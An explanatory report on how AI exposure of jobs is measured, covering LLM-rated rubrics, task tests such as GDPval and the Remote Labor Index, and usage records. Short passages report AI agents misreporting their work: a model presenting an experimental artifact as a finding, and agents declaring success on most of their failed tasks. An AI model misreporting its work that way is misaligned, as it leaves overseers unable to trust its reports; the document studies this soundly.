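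The quality condition may also have affected the labels less than the paper suggests. The full rubric, in the appendix, uses the phrase "equivalent quality" under E0 and E1 but without the footnote's definition. Its instructions for E2 and E3 set a condition on time but none on quality. The paper's summary of E2 does mention quality, so the omission may be an oversight. The omission matters because E2 and E3 make up about two thirds of the exposed tasks in the human labels and three quarters in GPT-4's.

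Eloundou and colleagues write that general-purpose models may stay unreliable for some tasks and that specialised software or human review can make up for this. They note that lawyers benefit only if they can trust an answer without checking the original documents. They add that their raters may have misjudged the models' reliability in unfamiliar occupations, and that adoption may depend on progress with problems such as fabricated facts and misalignment. They therefore treat errors mainly as something that slows adoption after the exposure score is fixed.

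### The allergist's prescription

The rubric labels one of its example tasks E2 even though the task still needs human oversight. The task, for allergists and immunologists, is to prescribe medication such as antihistamines, antibiotics and glucocorticosteroids. According to the explanation, the model can guess at diagnoses and write prescriptions and case notes, but a human still has to use judgment and knowledge to make the final decision.

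E2 is meant for tasks that need more software, but the reason given here is that the task needs a doctor. The example leaves out whether the doctor's part takes more than half the time. If most of the time goes to deciding which drug is safe for the patient, writing the prescription faster won't halve the total. The example also leaves out what happens if the doctor approves a wrong suggestion.

The scores then leave out the doctor's supervision. The half credit in β is meant to reflect the extra investment that new tools require, not the cost of supervision. In ζ, which gives full credit, the prescription counts as much as translating a leaflet.

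GPT-4 labelled a related task quite differently. In its study of AI's effects on the labour market, Anthropic notes that the 2023 scores rate "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" as fully exposed. Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for this, but thought the rating was right in that a language model could speed the task up. It lists human verification among the hurdles that can slow adoption. A refill is usually simpler than a first prescription, so a higher score is defensible. But someone still has to answer for the decision to authorise a refill, and that does not lower the score.

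Eloundou and colleagues found that people and GPT-4 tended to have trouble scoring tasks where a rule or norm calls for human oversight, judgment or empathy.

### Changing the model that grades

Scores can vary with the model that applies the rubric. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the same rubric and tasks to three newer models in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* They found the 3.6-fold gap in average exposure mentioned earlier, and agreement on labels fell as low as 57%.

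They then put the competing scores into a standard employment study, which compares how more and less exposed groups changed before and after AI arrived. In the data on individuals, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on which model did the grading. In the county data, the estimate was negative and statistically significant with one model's scores but positive and insignificant with another's. The positive estimate is compatible with no effect, so the models did not produce opposing findings. Still, the choice of scores would have determined whether a researcher reported that AI exposure went with job losses or reported no significant effect.

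Yin and colleagues argue that language models' rating errors are not random. Random errors would be less of a problem because they usually just shrink an estimate towards zero, whereas a model that overrates particular sorts of jobs can push an estimate either way.

Accounts of this study often quote a range of 14% to 51% but describe it differently. Northwestern University's own article, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, gives it as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. Yin's 2026 column for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, gives it as the share of occupations with high direct exposure. The first description fits the paper's abstract, which applies a factor of 3.6 to average exposure, because 51 divided by 14 is about 3.6.

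An occupation's exposure score can vary widely depending on which model assigns it. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, economists are 10% exposed using scores from GPT-4, just over 50% using GPT-5 and 80% using Anthropic's Claude. Claude gave high scores to jobs that involve managing people, from chief executives to factory supervisors, while Google's Gemini gave them very low scores. Lund and colleagues also report that the models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work.

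Newer models might score tasks higher because AI has improved. That would explain why GPT-5 gave higher scores than GPT-4, but not why Gemini and Claude, which are close in age, gave such different scores. The rubric's wording may contribute to these differences. It refers to "the most powerful OpenAI large language model," which meant GPT-4 in early 2023 and means a far stronger model now, but the next lines limit the model to 2,000 words and year-old knowledge. A rater that follows the first phrase assesses today's AI, while one that follows the limits assesses an outdated system. Re-running the old rubric with a newer model therefore does not clearly update the estimate.

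Yin and colleagues raise a more basic objection, quoted in the Northwestern article: "The approach is circular." It uses a language model to estimate what language models can do. A rater that overestimates their abilities will probably underestimate how often they go wrong, and both errors raise the score.

### Nine raters in Britain

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, built a British index to test which results hold when the rater changes. They paired each of 44 work activities from a national skills survey with each of 25 occupational groups and had nine models from three developers rate all 1,100 pairs. They changed the 2023 rubric to let the models spread probabilities across E0 to E3 instead of picking one label, and to count a task as exposed if AI saved a quarter of the time.

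The lower threshold leaves more room for errors and checking. Under the formula above, an hour-long task with a 20-minute check passes if the model fails up to a third of the time, compared with a twelfth under the 50% rule. The class definitions listed in the paper also contain no quality condition.

The nine models ranked British jobs similarly, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. Henseke and colleagues therefore analyze each job's rank rather than its absolute score. They also found that switching between versions of one developer's model changed the ratings as much as switching developers, while re-running the same model with a different random seed barely changed the ranking.

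They then ran every labour-market estimate nine times, once with each rater's scores. The pay gap between more and less exposed occupations narrowed after 2022 in all nine runs, though the trend had started before ChatGPT. All nine at first showed a fall in job adverts for more exposed occupations. Once the researchers allowed for how easily people can do each job from home, seven showed a significant rise and two a small fall.

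To report this, they pool the estimates in a way that adds disagreement between raters to the ordinary sampling error. The usual formula, due to the statistician Donald Rubin, is

Total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

where W is the average sampling variance, B is the variance between the raters' estimates, and m is the number of raters. Differences between raters made up about a twentieth of the total uncertainty in the pay result and 92% of it in the basic job-advert result. A researcher who had used one model for the adverts would have left out nearly all the uncertainty.

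### An index of what AI can learn

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, found much closer agreement with a different kind of question. They asked which tasks AI developers could train a system to do through reinforcement learning, in which the system tries a task repeatedly and learns from scored results. A model first classifies whether a task needs a body, and any task that does scores zero. The model rates each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight features, including whether someone can verify the result, whether software can simulate the setting, and whether the task leaves a product that others can inspect.

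Three models, from Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, produced occupation scores that correlated at 0.965 or more with the main set. Their average scores were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100, a far smaller gap than the 3.6-fold difference that Yin and colleagues found. The high correlations also contrast with Yin's remark, in the Northwestern article, that her models' rankings barely correlated.

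The design probably explains part of the contrast. About 44% of the tasks score zero because they are physical, and the models agreed on that step for about 94% of tasks, which by itself makes their scores more similar. Averaging eight ratings also reduces the effect of any single disagreement, whereas one changed label under the 2023 rubric moves a task by half a point or a full point on a scale from 0 to 1. Judging whether a task has a checkable result is also easier than guessing how many minutes AI would save.

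Verifiability also bears on reliability, because errors are easier to catch when the result can be checked. But the index measures whether a developer can grade the output during training, not how much effort a worker would need to check it or how much harm a missed error would do. Power plant operators score high on the index, though low on general exposure measures, because monitoring a plant has clear outcomes that software can simulate. The score doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake in the control room.

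### Averaging, ranges and evidence

The simplest remedy for these problems is to average the ratings of several models. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) used fourteen models to rate Chinese job adverts. A single model's reliability was 0.81 on exposure to language models, and the fourteen-model average reached 0.95 to 0.99 across all the dimensions rated. Henseke and colleagues report that reliability rose from 0.75 for one rater to 0.96 for nine.

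These gains follow from a standard formula. If r is the reliability of one rater, the average of k raters has reliability

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.75 and k = 9, R is 0.96, the same value Henseke and colleagues found. Adding raters moves R towards 1 whether or not the raters are right, because R measures only how closely another panel of similar raters would reproduce the scores.

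Publishing the spread of scores is a better safeguard than publishing only the average. Yin recommends in her column that researchers show the range of plausible estimates, and that governments avoid basing retraining plans on a single model's scores. This takes little extra work, since the tasks and the rubric stay the same. Readers can then see which conclusions hold under every rater, as the British pay result did, and which depend on the choice of rater.

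The third proposal is to make the raters use evidence. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, object that the usual method has a model label tasks from its general impressions, without a source. They collected over 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts, retrieved the passages relevant to each task, and gave them to the rating models along with O\*NET data on working conditions. Raising the model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is, changed more than 20% of the labels without this material and fewer than 1.6% with it.

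Where the two methods gave different labels, human annotators and AI judges preferred the evidence-based label in over 72% of cases. That is encouraging, but the AI judges also saw the written justifications, and a justification that cites sources tends to look better. The evidence-based scores also correlated 3.5% to 9.2% more strongly with records of real AI use, depending on the model. In their larger November index, the same researchers found that added context mainly shifts the level of exposure and has little effect on the ranking.

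News and abstracts are better evidence of capability than of reliability. A report that an insurer uses AI to process claims seldom gives the share of claims processed incorrectly. Mouchel and colleagues also keep the 50% time test, which requires equivalent quality. Their ratings draw on more information about what AI systems do, but still depend on a guess about how much checking the output needs.

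### The error that all raters share

Henseke and colleagues describe the problem with an equation. For a given task, the score from rater r is

G(r) = G\* + b + δ(r) + u(r)

G\* is the true exposure, u(r) is one-off noise, δ(r) is the rater's own consistent bias, and b is a bias all raters share. Averaging across raters reduces the noise, and also the individual biases if the panel is varied enough. It doesn't reduce b, and agreement between raters doesn't indicate how large b is.

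Assumptions about errors are probably part of b, the bias the models share. If every model takes "equivalent quality" to mean that the output is already correct, they will all overrate tasks where mistakes are common and slow to find. The models are also trained on much of the same writing about AI and jobs, some of which discusses the 2023 scores. A panel of fifty models would have the same tendencies.

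A better rubric could reduce the guesswork by having raters estimate separately how often the output would be wrong, how many minutes a competent person would need to check it, and who would bear the loss from a missed mistake. Readers could then see whether two raters disagree about how reliable the AI is or about how hard its output is to check. The error rates would still be opinions, because measuring them requires giving AI the tasks and grading the results.

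## Testing AI output on real tasks

To measure the error rate (p), researchers first turn a general task statement into specific assignments, called instances. For example, "Schedule staff" might become "draw up next week's rota for eight nurses, two of whom cannot work nights". AI systems complete the instances, and people who know the work judge whether each result is acceptable. The measured error rate is the share they reject, so it depends heavily on what the researchers tell them to accept.

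### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Matthias Mertens and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech, reports the broadest test of this kind. The July 2026 version describes the following procedure.

1. GPT-4 screened 18,786 O\*NET tasks and kept the 11,768 (62.6%) in which it estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time.
2. GPT-5 wrote six instances of each task, about 150 words long and pitched at an experienced worker. It also checked that each instance covered a meaningful part of the task, needed only a text answer and contained all the necessary information. The researchers dropped 232 tasks that did not yield enough valid instances.
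3. The researchers gave the instances to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. All the models received the same prompt, which limited answers to 700 words.
4. US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that an instance was realistic and representative, then rated five models' answers to it. The researchers did not tell them that AI had written the answers.

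The results so far cover 6,648 tasks, 12,078 instances and 60,845 ratings. The researchers discarded and re-collected about 43% of the original data because raters had failed attention checks, given nearly identical scores throughout or reported implausible task times.

Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would judge it. Scores of 1 to 3 mean the work must be substantially or completely redone, and scores of 4 to 6 mean it is useful after editing. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use as delivered, an 8 means it matches the work of an average worker, and a 9 means it is better than that.

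| Lowest score counted as success | Success rate | Error rate (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 7: just good enough | 60% | 40% |
| 8: as good as an average worker | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| 9: better than an average worker | 27% | 73% |

The answers and the judges are the same in all three rows, so the choice of threshold alone cuts the success rate by more than half. The 2023 rubric's "equivalent quality" is probably closest to a score of 8, because the rubric compares the AI's output with what the worker would have produced. An employer might accept a 7 for an internal memo and require a 9 for a pitch to a major client.

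Even at the most lenient threshold, AI's error rate leaves little time to spare under the 2023 time test. If a worker catches every unacceptable answer and redoes it by hand, a 40% error rate on a one-hour task uses up an average of 24 of the 30 minutes allowed, leaving six for prompting and checking. At a 50.3% error rate, no time is left. This calculation is too harsh, since workers can edit many of the rejected answers rather than start again, and the 41 models include some weak ones. Still, a 60% success rate doesn't mean AI halves the time on 60% of tasks.

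Success rates also vary by type of work, from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. The 69.0% covers only the written part of that work.

The raters' verdicts can also understate the error rate, because raters can only reject errors they notice. They could easily miss an invented regulation in a well-written 600-word answer. If raters noticed 80% of the bad answers and never rejected a good one, a 40% rejection rate would mean a true error rate of 50%.

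### The screening before the test

The success rates come from human judgments, but GPT-4 chose which tasks to test, using the kind of rubric-style judgment described in the previous section. If GPT-4 wrongly screened out a task, it never reached a human judge, however well current models might do it. The 10% threshold is much looser than the 50% in the 2023 rubric, which reduces this risk but also lets in tasks that AI barely speeds up.

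An exposure estimate based on these results depends on how it treats the 37% of tasks that GPT-4 removed. Counting them as failures would give a success rate across all O\*NET tasks of about 38% at the lowest threshold (0.626 × 0.60) and 17% at the highest. Those figures would still be too high in one respect, because many of the tested tasks are only partly text and the test covers only that part.

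GPT-5's checks narrow the sample further by requiring every instance to contain all the information needed. An office worker answering a billing query usually has to find the customer's account, read the earlier emails and perhaps ring the warehouse, but the test provides this information from the start. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their design excludes work with files and software, and repeated exchanges with other people.

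### Why long tasks scored almost as well as short ones

The study's title refers to two pictures of progress. In the "crashing waves" picture, AI nearly always succeeds at tasks below a certain length and nearly always fails above it, so each improvement suddenly brings a new group of tasks within reach. In the "rising tides" picture, success depends only weakly on length and improves everywhere at once. Mertens and colleagues found the second pattern. Their fitted curve for the lowest threshold is

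success rate = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

T is how many minutes the task takes a person. The curve gives about 69% for a six-minute task, 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had found that success rates fell much more steeply with task length on research and software tasks. Mertens and colleagues re-analysed METR's data and got a slope of −1.08, compared with −0.27 in their own data. For a model that succeeds 60% of the time, making the task ten times as long would lower the success rate to 34% with METR's slope and to 53% with theirs.

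They tested several explanations for the gap. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed its slope (−0.99). Raters may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but a typical guess would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They think the type of work is the most likely explanation, because METR's tasks tend to have one correct result, such as a fixed bug, while many office tasks have several acceptable ones.

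The test's format may also affect the results. Workers reported that the average instance took 10.6 hours by hand, but each instance was only about 150 words long and answers were limited to 700 words. Mertens and colleagues argue that the limit would hurt long tasks most and so make the curve steeper, and 84% of answers had fewer than 600 words anyway. But a rater might judge a 600-word answer to a three-day assignment as a good outline, rather than expect everything a colleague would deliver after three days.

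### The projection for 2030

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from roughly 60% to above 70% at the lowest quality threshold. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will meet that threshold 88% to 97% of the time, depending on task length. They project 85% to 96% for average-worker quality and 78% to 91% for better-than-average quality.

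The calculation uses the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures. A rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% over five quarters raises the odds from 1.5 to 2.33, which is growth of about 42% a year. If that pace continued from late 2025 to the start of 2030, the odds would reach roughly 11, a success rate of about 92% for the best models. Even if the odds keep growing at a constant rate, the success rate rises more and more slowly because it cannot exceed 100%.

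The projection assumes that progress continues at its 2024–25 pace, that newer models improve equally on short and long tasks, and that the curve keeps its shape near 100%, where there is little data. A different type of curve gave similar results. Mertens and colleagues call their figures an upper bound, because spending on computing power may stop growing so fast. But the newest model they tested dates from August 2025, and later results on harder work make a slowdown less likely.

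### Comparing AI with paid professionals

Some researchers compare the AI's output with work that a professional has already delivered. OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does this for 44 occupations. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a sample task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices, find the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and deliver an Excel file. Professionals from the same field compare the AI's deliverable with a professional's, and the main score is the share of comparisons in which they rate the AI's at least as good.

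GDPval's score doesn't translate directly into an error rate, because an AI report that is as flawed as the professional's counts as a tie, and one that loses the comparison can still be usable. GDPval's tasks are also self-contained, and Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* points out that such projects leave out what happens between tasks, such as attending meetings and building trust with clients.

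The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, in which AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out many steps on their own) attempt 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 freelancers. Scale AI, the company that developed the index with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports that the projects took a median of 11.5 hours of human work and a mean of 28.9. Staff at the Center compare each AI result with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

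When the index appeared in late 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The Decoder reports 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. The newer results also benefited from better supporting software, so not all of the rise is due to the models.

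Success rates on the index and the MIT test differ widely for work of similar length. For an 11.5-hour task, Mertens and colleagues' curve for average-worker quality gives a success rate of about 46%, while the best agent on the index reached 2.5% at around the same time. The agents had to produce complete files such as 3D models and edited video, while the MIT models wrote a few hundred words. An exposure estimate for an architect could use either number, but the index's tasks are closer to what an architect delivers.

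Scale AI also analysed why agents failed in the 2025 round. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% fell short of the quality a client would accept, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos, missing source files or empty folders. A client would notice an empty folder at once, but it might take an expert to find a subtle flaw in a floor plan. The best agent in that round earned $1,720 of the $143,991 that the projects were worth, or 1.2%. That is about half the share of projects it completed successfully, so it succeeded mostly on the cheaper ones. Economists who weight tasks by pay would therefore get a lower success rate.

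### Task length as a measure of ability

METR reports a length of time instead of a success rate. Its researchers record how long skilled people take on each task, run the AI on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the AI's success to the human time. The 50% task length is the human time at which the AI's predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% task length is defined the same way. Since success falls as tasks get longer, the 80% length is always shorter. A computer can usually score the results of the software tasks METR uses.

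People often quote the 50% figure as the length of task that AI "can do", but AI fails half the time on tasks of that length. At the 80% figure, it still fails one time in five, far more often than a payroll department would tolerate. Neither figure is a safe basis for estimating the task length at which AI is 99% reliable, because that part of the curve has few failures to measure.

Measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete also works poorly when length has little effect on success. On Mertens and colleagues' curve for all 41 models, the success rate is 50% for tasks of about 100 hours and 80% for tasks of under three seconds, and neither figure would help an employer. For the best models in their data, the length at which the success rate was 80% never exceeded about five minutes, even though the same models succeeded on about 70% of 1.5-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues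 therefore prefer to report changes in the success rate.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. This is partly because researchers can locate the 50% point only if models fail a fair number of the tasks. As models improve, researchers need increasingly long tasks and people willing to spend days or weeks completing them for comparison.

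### A research group tests its own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier trial in which AI failed all of one researcher's tasks. In the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it applies to its employees.

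The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on Epoch's grading rubric. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models still failed the task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. An economist could easily mistake the 65% partial credit for a 65% success rate. The models may also have earned that credit on easier items, such as suggesting research directions, while failing the harder item of turning those directions into workable experiments.

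In one failure from that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the conclusion would have been misled, because finding the mistake required checking the experiment's setup.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that six newer models also failed to meet the standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

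Epoch's result would look better if it had kept every task. Before the October results, it removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will show low success on the remaining tasks. An AI that usually succeeds can also be reliable enough when a person can see at a glance whether the output is right, as with the charts.

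The table compares what the percentages in these tests mean.

| Test | What the AI produces | Who judges | What the main number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* | A text answer of up to 700 words | Workers with experience of the job | Answers a manager would accept unedited |
| GDPval | A document, spreadsheet or similar file | Professionals in the field | Comparisons the AI wins or ties |
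| Remote Labor Index | A complete freelance project | Trained evaluators | Projects at least as good as the professional's |
| METR's task length | Mostly working software | Mostly automatic scoring | Human time at which AI succeeds 50% or 80% of the time |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | Research, charts, analysis | Epoch's staff | Rubric items met |

### Average success and dependable success

All these numbers are averages, and two systems with the same average can be very different to work with. Suppose two systems each handle 100 kinds of customer query and each gets 97% right. System A always answers 97 kinds correctly and always fails on the other three, while System B has a 97% chance of success on every query. Staff using A can learn which three kinds to handle themselves and leave the rest to the system. Staff using B have to check every answer, because any of them could be wrong.

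Repeating the test reveals the difference. If each system answers all 100 queries five times, A gets 97 kinds right every time, while B gets only about 86 right every time, since 0.97⁵ is 0.86. In general, let q be the chance of success on a particular task. Average success S is the mean of q over all the tasks, and dependable success D over k attempts is the mean of qᵏ. If each attempt is independent, D must lie between two limits:

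Sᵏ ≤ D ≤ S

D equals S when each task either always succeeds or always fails, and Sᵏ when every task has the same chance.

In the example, System B fails at least once over repeated tries on about 14% of the kinds of query, more than four times the 3% it fails on a single try. Both systems score 97% on a test that runs each query once, so an employer who sees only that score can't tell whether the failures are predictable.

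The MIT data cannot separate average success from dependable success, because each model answered each instance only once. If a model's average is 60%, the share of instances it would get right on all five of five attempts could be anywhere from 8% to 60%. If that share were near 60%, firms could hand over a fixed set of tasks entirely. If it were near 8%, they would get a useful draft most of the time but would usually have to read it before using it. Running the models again would be cheap, but paying people to rate five times as many answers would be expensive.

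A model's benchmark score can stay nearly the same between runs even if it passes different tasks each time. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which tests agents on office workflows across several apps, reports that results typically vary by less than 1% from run to run. On a set of 600 tasks, a model with a 10% chance of passing each task would also usually score within about a point of 10%, but it would pass a different set of about 60 tasks each time. Readers can judge whether a model is dependable only if researchers publish how often it passes each task.

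### What the tests don't measure

None of these tests counts the time a person would need to check the output. Mertens and colleagues excluded raters who spent too little time on the survey pages, so they must have recorded that time, which could give a rough estimate of the checking time (V). The estimate would probably be low, because a rater has less reason to verify a citation or re-add a column of figures than a manager who signs the document. Judges on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also see a professional's version beside the AI's. People using AI at work have no such version to compare with, so they may miss errors that the judges would notice.

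The main scores also do not reflect the loss from an unnoticed error (L). A dull cover letter and a wrong drug dose each count as one failure. The Remote Labor Index records what clients paid for each project, but a project's price can be a poor guide to the damage an error would cause. A wrong measurement in a $200 engineering drawing could ruin a much more expensive part.

Short tests also miss failures that appear only when an agent works unsupervised for hours, where an early mistake can affect everything after it. An agent with access to a company's accounts can send messages, overwrite records and then misreport what it did. AutomationBench can catch some of these errors, such as sending a notice to the wrong mailing list. Zapier, which sells automation software, reports that in one analysis Anthropic's Opus declared success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Google's Gemini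 in 91%.

Newer models have replaced some of these, and the rates may have changed. But a manager who relied on such reports would miss most of the failures. If an agent failed on 30% of its tasks and reported success in 80% of those cases, 24% of its tasks would be wrong but marked as done. The benchmark would record a 30% error rate whether or not the manager noticed the failures.

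## Using records of what people do with AI

Usage records show which tasks people choose to give AI, with their own data and deadlines, whereas researchers chose the tasks in the tests described above. AI companies hold records of millions of conversations, and several now publish figures on the kinds of work they involve. The records are good evidence of what people find worth doing with AI, but much weaker evidence of how often it makes mistakes.

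### Matching conversations to tasks

Users rarely say which O\*NET task they are working on, so software has to infer it. Anthropic's classifier, Clio, converts each conversation and each O\*NET task statement into numbers that represent their meaning, then assigns the conversation to the nearest task, as Yin and Ogut (2026) explain in *Who Uses AI?*

This matching often goes wrong because an O\*NET task combines an activity with an occupational purpose, and a conversation may show only the activity. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares task figures from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot with a national survey of workers. OpenAI's classification puts more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under "Edit written materials or documents", yet only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that include this task. For example, a nurse's request for help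 polishing a discharge letter may be classified as an editor's task.

The ten most common tasks account for 46% to 61% of use in the three companies' records, compared with 22% in the survey. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. An exposure estimate based on one company's records includes their misclassifications, which overstate use in occupations with generic task descriptions and understate it elsewhere.

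### Anthropic's observed exposure

The best-known measure of this kind is observed exposure, which Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) introduced in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a report for Anthropic. It combines Claude records from August and November 2025 with the 2023 rubric scores. Mouchel and colleagues write the formula for a single task as

r = [at least 100 work uses] × [2023 score of at least 0.5] × α

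Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The factor α, which gives more weight to automated use, is 1 if Claude does the task with little human input and 0.5 if Claude only assists a person. The threshold of 100 uses is about 0.0025% of the traffic. An occupation's score is the average of r over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

Suppose the records contain 400 uses of Claude at work to enter supplier invoices, and the 2023 score for this task is 1. In 80% of the uses, Claude processes the invoice automatically, and in the other 20% it helps a clerk. Then α is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and r is also 0.9. If a clerk spends 30% of the week on invoices and no other task qualifies, the occupation scores 0.27.

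The table shows what happens to the task's score when one detail changes.

| Change to the invoice example | Task score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| A person works with Claude every time | 0.5 |
| 99 work uses instead of 400 | 0 |
| 2023 score of 0 instead of 1 | 0 |
| 2023 score of ½ instead of 1 | 0.9 |
| Claude gets 40% of the invoices wrong | 0.9 |

The formula has no term for errors, so the last change doesn't affect the score. A high error rate would lower the score only if it discouraged so many people from using Claude that use fell below the threshold, or made people supervise Claude more closely.

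The 2023 scores also affect the result, which is why *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* classifies observed exposure as a hybrid measure. About 3% of Claude usage falls on tasks that the rubric rated infeasible, and the formula discards it. For tasks that clear the threshold, integration-dependent exposure gets full credit instead of the usual half. Massenkoff and McCrory say that every step involves judgment calls and report that the ranking of jobs barely changes under many alternatives, but this doesn't show that the scores themselves are stable.

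### Why 94% feasible became 33% covered

According to Anthropic, 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations are feasible for AI under the 2023 scores, while observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry keyers are at 67%. About 30% of US workers are in occupations with zero observed exposure, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders.

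The share of computing work for which anyone uses Claude is probably higher than 33%, because assisted use counts only half toward that score. The qualifying tasks could make up anywhere from 33% of the work, if Claude automates all of them, to 66%, if it only ever assists. The weighting could therefore account for as much as 33 of the 61 points between the two figures.

Anthropic suggests several reasons for the rest, including limits on what the models can do, legal constraints, missing software and the need for people to verify the output. Only some of these concern reliability, and the gap alone can't show how much each contributes, let alone how much comes from alignment-related failures.

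Anthropic also compared observed exposure with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure. By that trend, an occupation at 75% would be projected to grow 4.5 points less over the decade than one at zero. The 2023 scores alone showed no such relationship. This is modest support for the measure, since it shows only slight agreement with government forecasts, which may themselves be wrong about AI.

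### Counting whether the AI succeeded

Microsoft's study of its Bing Copilot assistant, *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), does account for whether the AI succeeded. The researchers analysed roughly 200,000 conversations from 2024, using a language model to identify both the work activity the user was pursuing and the activity the AI was performing. If someone asks how to clear a printer jam, for example, the user is operating office equipment and the AI is training someone to use it. They separated the two because a worker may delegate some activities to AI and only get help with others.

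The researchers measured success using the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that some users clicked, which gave a satisfaction rate for each activity, and a language model's judgment of whether the AI had completed the user's task. An activity adds to an occupation's "AI applicability score" if it appears often enough in the conversations, and it adds more if the completion rate is higher and the AI can handle a larger part of it.

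This comes closer to an error rate than observed exposure does, but both measures of success leave out anything that happens after the conversation ends. A user may click thumbs-up on a well-written answer and discover a week later that one of its references doesn't exist. The completion rate, like the test scores in the previous section, counts all failures equally, however much harm they do.

For its January *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude judge whether each task in a week of records from November 2025 had succeeded. Claude judged 67% of conversations on its consumer site, Claude.ai, to be successful, and 49% of records from the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. On Claude.ai, the success rate was 78% for managing personal life and 61% for software development.

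In the API records, success fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person under an hour to about 45% on those of five hours or more, crossing 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai it fell much more slowly, and extending the trend puts the 50% point at about 19 hours. Anthropic suggests that conversation helps because users can break up a long task and correct Claude as they go. If so, the 19-hour estimate partly reflects human supervision.

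These rates are hard to compare with test results for several reasons:

- **Users choose the tasks.** If they avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the success rate overstates how well it would do on all the tasks in a job. Anthropic adds that a better model might not raise the rate, because people may respond by giving it harder work.
- **Claude grades its own work.** Anthropic checked the ratings against a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and calls them directionally accurate rather than exact. The grader also can't see what happened to the output afterwards.
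- **API records can be fragments.** Each one is a single prompt and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so some apparent failures may be unfinished steps.

Success also varies with who is using the system. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points within narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 after also controlling for factors such as country and choice of model. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better, or people who got poor results may have stopped using it. An error rate from one group of users may therefore not apply to another.

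### Adjusting exposure for success

Anthropic's January report also used the success rates to calculate what it calls effective AI coverage, the share of a worker's day that Claude could complete successfully:

Effective coverage = Σ (share of working time × success rate)

If workers spend half their time on a task with an 80% success rate and a fifth on one with a 50% rate, and Claude isn't used for the rest, the job's effective coverage is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Data entry workers score high even though Claude covers only two of their nine tasks, because the task that takes the most time, entering data from documents, has a high success rate. Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but they score lower than that suggests because it doesn't cover the laboratory research that takes most of their time.

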